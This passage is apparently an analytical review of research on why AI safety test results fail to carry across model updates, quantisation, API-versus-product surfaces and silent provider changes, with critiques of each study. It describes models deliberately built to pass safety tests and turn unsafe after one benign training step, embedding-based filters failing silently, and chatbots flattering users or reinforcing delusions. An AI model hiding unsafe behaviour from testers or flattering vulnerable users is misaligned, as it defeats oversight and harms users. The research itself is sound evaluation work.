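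*QUAIL* (2026) confirms that most of the unlearning methods it tested are vulnerable to quantisation. With one method, a score for remembering the removed text rose from 0 to 24.4 after quantisation. But the effect is avoidable. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a memorisation score on news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8, while a quantised model that had unlearned nothing scored 46.4.

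### A pass before an update

In all these experiments, a model passes its tests but an altered copy does worse. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that no amount of questioning the original model can rule out such a failure.

They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* an output that the model must not give. A model *f* with weights θ is *O*-aligned if *f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. Now let someone train the model for one step on a dataset *V*. The new weights are

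θ⁺ = θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*),

where *L* is the training loss and α ≥ 0 the size of the step. The model is *V*-robustly *O*-aligned if it remains *O*-aligned after this step for every α. The theorem holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, and has two parts:

1. *O*-aligned ⇏ *V*-robustly *O*-aligned. A model can avoid every forbidden output before the step and produce one after it.
2. No black-box test, meaning one that sees only the model's inputs and outputs, can certify that a model is *V*-robustly *O*-aligned, even with unlimited queries.

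The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a matrix *W*₁ and then by *W*₂. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing these with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because *A*⁻¹*A* cancels. But the gradients change, so the same training step affects the two networks differently.

For example, if the weights are single numbers, a model with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 returns its input unchanged, and so does one with *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. For an input of 1, a training step that lowers the first model's output to 0.998 lowers the second's to 0.90. With large matrices, *A* can be chosen so that the step produces a particular forbidden output. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs a model can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

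The proof assumes a network with enough spare parameters, a single step of plain gradient descent, and some mild technical conditions. The requirement that a robust model survive a step of any size is also strict, since a large enough step can wreck any model. Bakman and colleagues reply that such a step may make a model less useful but should not introduce forbidden behaviour. The theorem shows only that some fragile model exists for each dataset *V*. It does not show that such models are common, or that one model is fragile to every dataset, and it does not rule out testing the model again after the update.

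To show that fragile language models can exist in practice, Bakman and colleagues built some deliberately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to meet two goals at once: to behave well with their current weights, and to behave badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then applied single steps on various harmless datasets to these models and to unmodified ones. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

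| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, unmodified | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile version of Mistral looked safer than the unmodified one. Both fragile models revealed none of a set of supposedly forgotten facts about fictitious authors before the Alpaca update, and all of them after it. The maths problems, which resemble Alpaca least, mostly failed to trigger the change. The method did not work at all with a step a hundredth the size of the largest tested, and the resulting models already failed many tests before the update.

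A pass before an update therefore doesn't guarantee a pass after it, however many probes the tester used. This doesn't show that ordinary updates usually cause such a collapse, since the same updates left the unmodified Llama almost unchanged and lowered Mistral's score by at most 7 points. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether hair-trigger models ever arise without deliberate training. But real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the experiments with harmless data show that it can cause slower losses of the same kind.

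### Safety classifiers that read a model's internal state

Updating a model's weights can also disable a safety filter, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Some filters are small classifiers that read the main model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. The classifier learns which regions of the embedding space correspond to harmful text. If retraining moves the embeddings, harmful text may fall outside those regions and the classifier may miss it.

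In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Shifting the embeddings reduced ROC-AUC from 85 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72 percent of its errors with high confidence. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

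Sahoo and colleagues created these shifts artificially by adding random noise to the embeddings, pushing them all in one direction, or rotating them. They did not compare the embeddings of two real versions, and they list the size of the shifts that real updates cause as an open question.

The noise was also much larger than the paper suggests. It describes a noise level of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but by its own formula, noise of that level in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. Adding that to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees. Half that noise, a turn of about 17 degrees, lowered the classifier's ROC-AUC by less than 5 percent. The experiment shows that a filter of this kind can fail without warning, but not that a typical update would make it fail. A filter that runs as a separate model and reads only the text avoids this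 problem because it does not depend on the main model's embeddings.

### From open models to commercial ones

Fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation can each make a model refuse less, so a lower refusal rate in a commercial model does not show which of them, if any, was responsible. The provider may also have combined all three and added safety training afterwards. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results varied with the data, the chat format and the rounding method. Even the direction of an effect may therefore differ in a larger model. The experiments show which causes are possible, but to identify the cause in a closed model, a tester would need the provider's records or access to versions that differ in only one respect.

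## The same model through the API and through the product

Outside testers can at least send the same probes to a commercial model through its API and its chat product and compare the answers. They cannot confirm that the provider runs the same weights behind both, but if it does, any difference must come from the product settings or the serving stack.

### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University ran a large comparison of this kind. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Every system answered each question five times through the API and five times through the product. A program opened a fresh browser and a new chat for each question, waited until all the sessions were ready, and submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update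 between the two measurements cannot explain the results.

Six of the nine benchmarks test general ability, such as school maths or common sense. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and BBQ uses questions that invite a social stereotype. AITA tests sycophancy with posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a second version with the moral roles reversed, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. None of the benchmarks includes requests for harmful help or a secret, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety and leakage probes.

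The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the product (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gap varied much more on individual benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 percent on AITA through the API and 44.2 percent in the product. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.3 percent through both on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, scores were significantly higher through the API in 40 and significantly higher in the product in 2, both for GPT-5.3 Instant, on BBQ and the common-sense test HellaSwag.

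Some rankings reversed between the API and the product. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 on BBQ through the API (92.8 versus 91.5 percent) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8 versus 93.9). On WinoGrande, another common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 5.1 points ahead of Haiku 4.5 through the API and slightly behind it in the product. Rankings carried over well only where the systems' scores were far apart. The rank correlation between the API and the product was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from 12 to 63 percent, and 0.11 on the knowledge test MMLU, where they ranged from 92 to 96 percent.

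Wang and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's 4.6-point gap between the API and the product with the average API difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which they put at 4.5 points. They conclude that switching between the API and the product can matter as much as changing the model version. They calculated the two figures differently, so gains and losses can cancel out in the first but not in the second. A simple average of the absolute differences in their full results still supports their conclusion, giving 5.0 points between the API and the product and 3.9 between versions.

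However, the conclusion depends on one benchmark, WinoGrande, on which GPT-5.4 scored 94.0 percent through the API and 75.0 in ChatGPT. Without WinoGrande, the averages are 3.3 points for the surface and 4.4 for the version. The WinoGrande gap had a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of around 11 points between runs (4.9 × √5), so one or two bad runs may have produced much of the gap.

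### Imitating the product through the API

Copying a product's system prompt may not be enough to make API tests a good substitute for product tests. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the providers' system prompts to their API requests for five systems. This made the API less consistent, and so closer to the products. Two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 97.2 percent of the time without the prompt and 95.4 percent with it, compared with 94.8 percent for the products. But the accuracy gap between the API and the products shrank by only 0.1 points, and 22 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark still differed significantly.

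They also varied temperature, reasoning effort and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. Neither temperature nor top-p changed accuracy significantly. Reasoning effort did in one of eight tests, where it changed GPT-5.4's HellaSwag score by 2.2 points.

These experiments did not cover the largest gaps. To save money, Wang and colleagues varied the settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag. If ChatGPT gives GPT-5.4 less time to reason than the API does, the effect might have appeared on WinoGrande, where they did not vary the settings. They did not examine Haiku's 28-point gap on AITA at all, because no copy of its system prompt was available. The finding that API settings do not reproduce the product is therefore well supported for the system prompts they had and weaker for everything else. The API and the product may also use different weights. Wang and colleagues call this the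 study's central limitation and do not attribute the gaps to any single layer.

### Web search

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and in ChatGPT without logging in, each with and without web search. They asked 198 BBQ questions and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safe behaviour, three times in each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

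| | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| BBQ, search | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SafetyBench, search reversed the direction of the gap, and both gaps are statistically significant. A tester who left search at its default on each surface could therefore be measuring the effects of both search and the surface.

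The BBQ result without search is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06), but it is in the opposite direction from the Stanford audit, in which GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the product. Both teams used the same API alias, but it may have pointed to different snapshots when they ran their tests. They also drew different samples of questions, and one team used a ChatGPT Enterprise account while the other used no account. The direction of the gap is therefore not settled, even for one model name and one benchmark.

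Encarnación and colleagues also checked whether the surfaces differ by more than repeated runs do. Suppose that, for one question, the API gives answer *a* with probability *p*ₐ and ChatGPT gives it with probability *q*ₐ. Two API runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₐ², two ChatGPT runs with probability 1 − Σ*q*ₐ², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₐ*q*ₐ. The last exceeds the average of the first two by

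½ Σ(*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)²,

which is zero only if both surfaces give every answer equally often. On BBQ without search, the three disagreement rates were 8.9, 10.0 and 13.0 percent, an excess of about 3.5 points. On SafetyBench they were 4.3, 8.2 and 10.3 percent, an excess of about 4. This method can detect a difference even when the two surfaces have the same average accuracy, because it compares answers question by question.

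ChatGPT also gave longer answers than the API. Without search, 39 percent of the API's SafetyBench answers contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5 percent of ChatGPT's. In a safety probe, the extra text would give a judge more to object to.

The study offers little evidence about refusals. The model declined to answer only 6 times in 4,812, on four BBQ questions, and usually answered the same question on another run. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That may be true of harmful requests, but these were harmless multiple-choice questions.

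### Long conversations with a user who is losing touch with reality

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a Princeton-led team, ran a test much closer to a safety probe. They had an open-weight model, Kimi K2, write to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 as a trusting user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. They used 14 opening messages and continued each conversation for 20 turns, testing both versions through both the API and the ChatGPT product, for a total of 56 conversations. For the API, they used the two aliases that OpenAI provides to match the models in ChatGPT.

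Two research assistants graded every answer. They marked four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (disagreement, calming, changing the subject and referral to outside help), each with a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
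|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, product | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, product | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than through the product, with a difference in harmful behaviour of about 2.7 standard errors. ChatGPT-5 seems to show the opposite pattern, but the evidence is weak. Its harmful behaviour scores are nearly the same in both, and the difference in protective behaviour is about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

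Some of the better answers from ChatGPT-4o in the product may have come from another model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI had announced it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and that nothing indicates the API does this. The gap also depended on conversation length. The API version of ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more from the start, but the product reached the same level by about turn 15. The product would have looked considerably safer in a five-turn probe than in a twenty-turn one.

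The assistants copied every message to and from ChatGPT by hand, which limited the study to 14 conversations per condition. They graded as they copied, so at least one grader must have known which product each answer came from. Their turn-by-turn scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. They agreed fairly well about referrals to help (0.68) and hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09). The overall pattern is more reliable than these figures suggest, because each assistant's scores and a GPT-5 judge's scores led to the same main results.

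Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 openings from mid-August. The August results came from SpiralBench, the automated benchmark on which they had based their method. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-5 was the only judge in this comparison, but ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a fault in the judge or the simulated user is a less likely explanation.

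Kirgis and colleagues describe the reversal as a change in the same model. But the name they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias, so OpenAI may have replaced the weights behind it. When a team spends weeks copying conversations by hand, an update of this size between the API tests and the product tests could easily be mistaken for a difference between the API and the product.

### Whether the product holds more back

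In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), for *Dual Standards*, put 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, hate, sexuality and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They sent each one once through the API and once on the website, where they had to collect the answers by hand because the site blocked their automation. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more, meaning that they withhold, soften or hedge more of the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge considered moderated:

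| Judge | Gemini, API | Gemini, website | ChatGPT, API | ChatGPT, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 55 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 84 | 69 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 81 | 13 | 86 |
| Trained classifier | 89 | 78 | 26 | 86 |

The human annotators found almost no difference between the website and the API. For ChatGPT, they judged the website stricter on 3 statements and the API stricter on 1, while Claude rated the website stricter on 78 and the API stricter on 5. Neither the human nor the GPT-4o judgments differ significantly from an even split for either product (exact McNemar test, smallest *p* = 0.12). The classifier scored each answer separately, and by its scores Gemini's API was stricter than its website.

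The judges also disagreed about individual statements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the human annotators and Claude was 0.24 for Gemini and 0.04 for ChatGPT. More than half of the sharpest disagreements concerned answers that gave real information along with cautions, which some judges counted as moderation and others as helpful context. ChatGPT's website answers were on average twice as long as those from the API, which left more room for cautions, and Claude may have been detecting this.

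The study's design adds to the uncertainty. Lipphardt and colleagues gave the API a short instruction as a system prompt but put the same instruction in the user's message on the website, so the input was not quite identical. They also included no harmless questions, so they could not measure over-refusal.

### An injured user who types or speaks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, compared the API with two versions of the product, text and voice. They used a single scenario, in which an upset user describes being hurt during a quarrel, and ran it 30 times per condition in July 2026. The API received recorded speech, except for Claude's, which accepts no audio and received a transcript with measurements of the voice. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 30 answers told the user to get medical care, and the second is how many asked whether the user was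 safe or hurt:

| | API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30, 0 | 25, 22 | 30, 23 |
| Gemini | 30, 0 | 25, 8 | 30, 28 |
| GPT | 30, 0 | 21, 15 | 30, 4 |
| Grok | 30, 0 | 10, 4 | 30, 0 |

The APIs recommended medical care on every run but never asked about the user's safety. The voice apps recommended care less often but sometimes asked about safety. The APIs would therefore score higher than the voice apps on a probe that passes any answer recommending care, but lower on one that requires the model to ask about safety.

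Most of the API results come from different models than the product results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app, while OpenAI's and xAI's API models were audio models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 has the same name on every surface. Lee and colleagues collected the GPT product answers in a ChatGPT mode designed for tasks, and 8 of the 30 answers from OpenAI's API hit a length limit. No safety questions appeared in the results from any of the four APIs, but the study cannot show that the surface caused this.

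The comparison between the text and voice apps is better controlled because Lee and colleagues list the same model name for both. The fall in medical advice from text to voice is clear for Grok and GPT, and borderline for Claude and Gemini (*p* = 0.05 for each, Fisher's exact test). Lee and colleagues argue that shorter answers cannot fully explain the fall, because GPT's median length was almost the same in voice (113 words) and text (118). But GPT's voice answers ranged from 16 to 231 words, and those without medical advice had a median of 26, whereas no text answer had fewer than 95. Very short answers could therefore account for much of the fall.

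The coding is also open to doubt. Two coauthors coded every answer and a third checked a sample, but the paper does not report how often they agreed. One published example counts a remark that an injury sounds concerning as medical advice, although the coding rules require an explicit instruction to seek care. The study used only one scenario, so its results may not extend to other emergencies.

### Does an update look the same on both surfaces?

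The product was more protective than the API for ChatGPT-4o and perhaps less so for ChatGPT-5. In the Stanford audit, the product was more sycophantic than the API for six of the seven systems and slightly less so for GPT-5.3 Instant. A product can add warnings to its answers and still flatter users more, so "stricter" can mean different things in different probes.

For a tester who compares versions, a steady gap would do no harm. If the product always scored *c* points below the API, then *c* would cancel when the tester subtracted the old version's score from the new one's, and both surfaces would show the same change. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues allow a check, because each tested two OpenAI models on both surfaces. The first three rows compare GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.4 Thinking in percentage points, and the last two compare ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5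 in points per turn:

| Measure | Change through the API | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | +7.6 | +6.7 |
| Resistance to sycophancy (AITA) | +17.2 | +5.0 |
| Correct answers on bias questions (BBQ) | +1.3 | −3.1 |
| Harmful behaviour in long conversations | −10.8 | −5.1 |
| Protective behaviour in long conversations | +4.8 | +0.8 |

Only factual knowledge changed by about the same amount through the API and in the product. In every other row, the two changes differ by at least 2.6 standard errors, which is more than chance would easily produce. When tested through the API, ChatGPT-5 appeared far more protective than ChatGPT-4o, but in the product the improvement was smaller than its standard error. On BBQ, the newer model did better than the older one on only one of the two surfaces.

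Therefore, no fixed correction can turn an API result into a product result, even for successive models from one provider. The evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and one pair also switches from an instant model to a reasoning model. None of the five studies ran a leakage probe.

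## Watching what is served under an unchanged model name

A tester who repeats a probe under the same identifier may be testing a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model twice the size. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a tester who did not read it could easily have reported the new model's results as a change in Mistral 7B.

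Providers do not announce every change, so several research groups have built tests that detect unannounced changes from the outside. These tests show whether a system's answers have changed, but not whether the system has become more or less safe.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from two sources. The sources can be the same API on two dates, or a hosting company's API and a copy that the tester runs from the published weights.

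The tester then takes every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. If *S*₁₁ is the average similarity of two answers from the first source, *S*₂₂ that of two from the second, and *S*₁₂ that of one from each, the test statistic is

*D* = *S*₁₁ + *S*₂₂ − 2*S*₁₂.

When each answer is equally likely from both sources, *D* is zero on average. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates *D* after each shuffle. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a *D* at least as large as the original.

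If only identical answers counted as similar, *D* would equal Σ(*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)², which is twice the excess disagreement that Encarnación and colleagues calculated for ChatGPT and its API. Long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues also count partial overlap. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, their test detected quantised and watermarked copies of open models at a median rate of 77 percent across the alterations. It also detected fine-tuning on programming examples from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to be related to what the provider changed.

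*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares features of the text, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. This method could tell five OpenAI models apart, but the test used thousands of texts per model, and those models differed much more than two versions of one model usually do.

### The probability of a single token

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to detect changes at very low cost. They send only the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

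These values vary slightly from one request to the next, mainly because of the batching effect described by Horace He and colleagues. The tester therefore repeats the request about ten times on each date and averages the results. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the two dates, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

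Shuffling the requests between the dates gives a *p*-value, as before.

One letter is enough because retraining or quantisation usually alters nearly all the weights, which shifts the model's predictions a little for every input. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the test by Gao and colleagues. Many of the alterations were much smaller than those Gao and colleagues had in mind, down to a single training step.

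The method's main limitation is access to log probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, and only 23 percent of its working endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) returned them. For safety testing, the choice of "x" as the input is also a limitation. A new filter that blocks only harmful requests would not change the answer to "x", so the method would miss it, even though the filter could reverse the result of a safety probe.

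### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, presents B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. B3IT looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose the scores of the two leading tokens differ by *d*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first with probability

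*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

With a tie, *d* is zero and *p* is 50 percent. If an update raises *d* to 0.05, *p* rises to only 51 percent at temperature 1, but to 99 percent at temperature 0.01. At the lower temperature, an input that used to produce two answers now nearly always produces one.

A small change in *d* moves *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* per unit, and a single draw has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(*p*(1 − *p*))/*T*. For a tie, this is 1/(2*T*), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token has a clear lead, lowering the temperature shrinks *p*(1 − *p*) so quickly that the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for a full vocabulary and almost any direction of change in the weights.

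To find such inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes them fairly common. On most of the commercial APIs tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then samples five of these inputs 50 times each as a reference and samples them three times each at every later check.

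| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Log probabilities | Text, at or near temperature zero |
| Preparation | 200–250 reference answers | About 10 one-token answers | Usually under 1,500 requests to find inputs, then 250 one-token answers |
| Each later check | 200–250 answers of 50–250 tokens | About 10 one-token answers | 15 one-token answers |

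All three methods are cheap. An audit with Model Equality Testing cost less than a dollar per endpoint. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 with log probabilities and $2.20 with B3IT. The B3IT estimate is higher mostly because it is based on fifteen requests an hour instead of one.

B3IT found at least one usable input on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. It fails when a provider hides the reasoning text, because the tester can't see the first token. It also needs a low temperature, so in its published form it would not suit GPT-6 Astra, which accepts no custom temperature.

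### What continuous monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes involved open-weight models.

Most of the endpoints served open models, so those models' 92 percent share of the silent changes may not hold more generally. Rates are more informative. The endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which serve mainly open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Published weights therefore offer little assurance that a hosting company will keep serving a model in the same way.

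OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, including the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation. This is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (3/6.9). Azure's copy of GPT-4o did change once.

The monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. OpenAI could have made many smaller adjustments without triggering an alert.

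The method also cannot identify what caused a change. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

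With B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes at 8. At one of them, Together AI had replaced Mistral 7B, which confirms that the method can detect a real switch. The researchers suspect that two other hosts similarly replaced a DeepSeek model. The remaining changes have no public explanation.

### OpenAI's configuration labels

Testers would not need statistical detection if providers labelled each configuration reliably. OpenAI's older Completions API returns a system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of this field between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so differences between readings should come from OpenAI's side.

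| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7% | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots returned dozens of values. Two randomly chosen readings can't match more often than the most common value appears, so for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, two readings drawn at random from the two months would differ at least 90 percent of the time. A tester who saved one value in May and a different one in October would have learned almost nothing from the difference.

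Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six model names refers to a configuration stable enough to support a safety claim. Their evidence is that the labels change. A different label may reflect new weights, but it may equally reflect different hardware or a routine software update, and OpenAI does not publish what the labels mean. The study did not run safety probes, so it gives no evidence that any model became more or less safe.

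The log-probability monitoring suggests that many label changes have little effect on output. It found no large change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but the same snapshot returned 129 labels in two months of 2026. The periods don't overlap, so this is only suggestive.

The field is still useful for checking which snapshot an alias points to. The readings for gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

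### Refusal probes repeated every two weeks

AI Watchman, a public monitoring system, measures behaviour directly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as abortion, policing and censorship in China. Every two weeks the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page. A response counts as a refusal if it contains an error code or any phrase from a list. Because the pages are encyclopedia articles, the system mostly measures over-refusal.

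In September 2025 GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 percent on 18 August to 60 percent on 1 September. GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from zero to 20 percent in the week of 2 September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject.

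These percentages represent very few pages. The selection procedure aimed for ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel is probably about four pages. GPT-5's increase came from two pages, on the history of abortion and on medical abortion, and GPT-4.1's 30 percent came from three. Each model saw each page only once per round, and over the whole period GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds and repeated them in others. With hundreds of topics, the count for some would probably jump by a few pages even if nothing had changed.

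Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had never refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds. If it had been refusing that page 75 percent of the time all along, the chance of it repeating the page in three successive rounds would have been only 1.6 percent (0.25³). This supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that refusals about abortion probably increased. But they had no earlier set of 100 runs to compare with, and they describe no similar check for the pages about Israel.

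Both increases coincided with news events: ceasefire negotiations over Gaza in late August, and the Texas legislature's passage on 3 September of a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. Dai and colleagues say OpenAI may have been responding to such events, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

The coincidence is weak evidence because the system tracks subjects that are regularly in the news, so an increase on almost any topic, in almost any fortnight, would have fallen close to some relevant event. The dates are also imprecise. A round of queries takes about ten days, and the system dates every answer to the completion of its batch, so some answers dated 2 September may come from late August. The explanations in GPT-5's new refusals referred to dosages and dangerous procedures, which would also fit a stricter rule on medical instructions in general,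 and such explanations are not reliable evidence of the cause.

The log-probability monitoring covered OpenAI's endpoints during the same summer and found no large changes. So if GPT-4.1 did become stricter about these topics, the cause was probably a filter that reacts to particular content, or retraining too slight to trigger the alert.

AI Watchman's list of phrases also misses some refusals. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April, it produced a different text that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. AI Watchman would record the second answer as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase.

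Cost limits this kind of monitoring. One round costs about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, compared with about 14 cents for a year of tracking a single token every hour. Running every page often enough to calculate error bounds could multiply the cost by a hundred.

### One model name on different hosts

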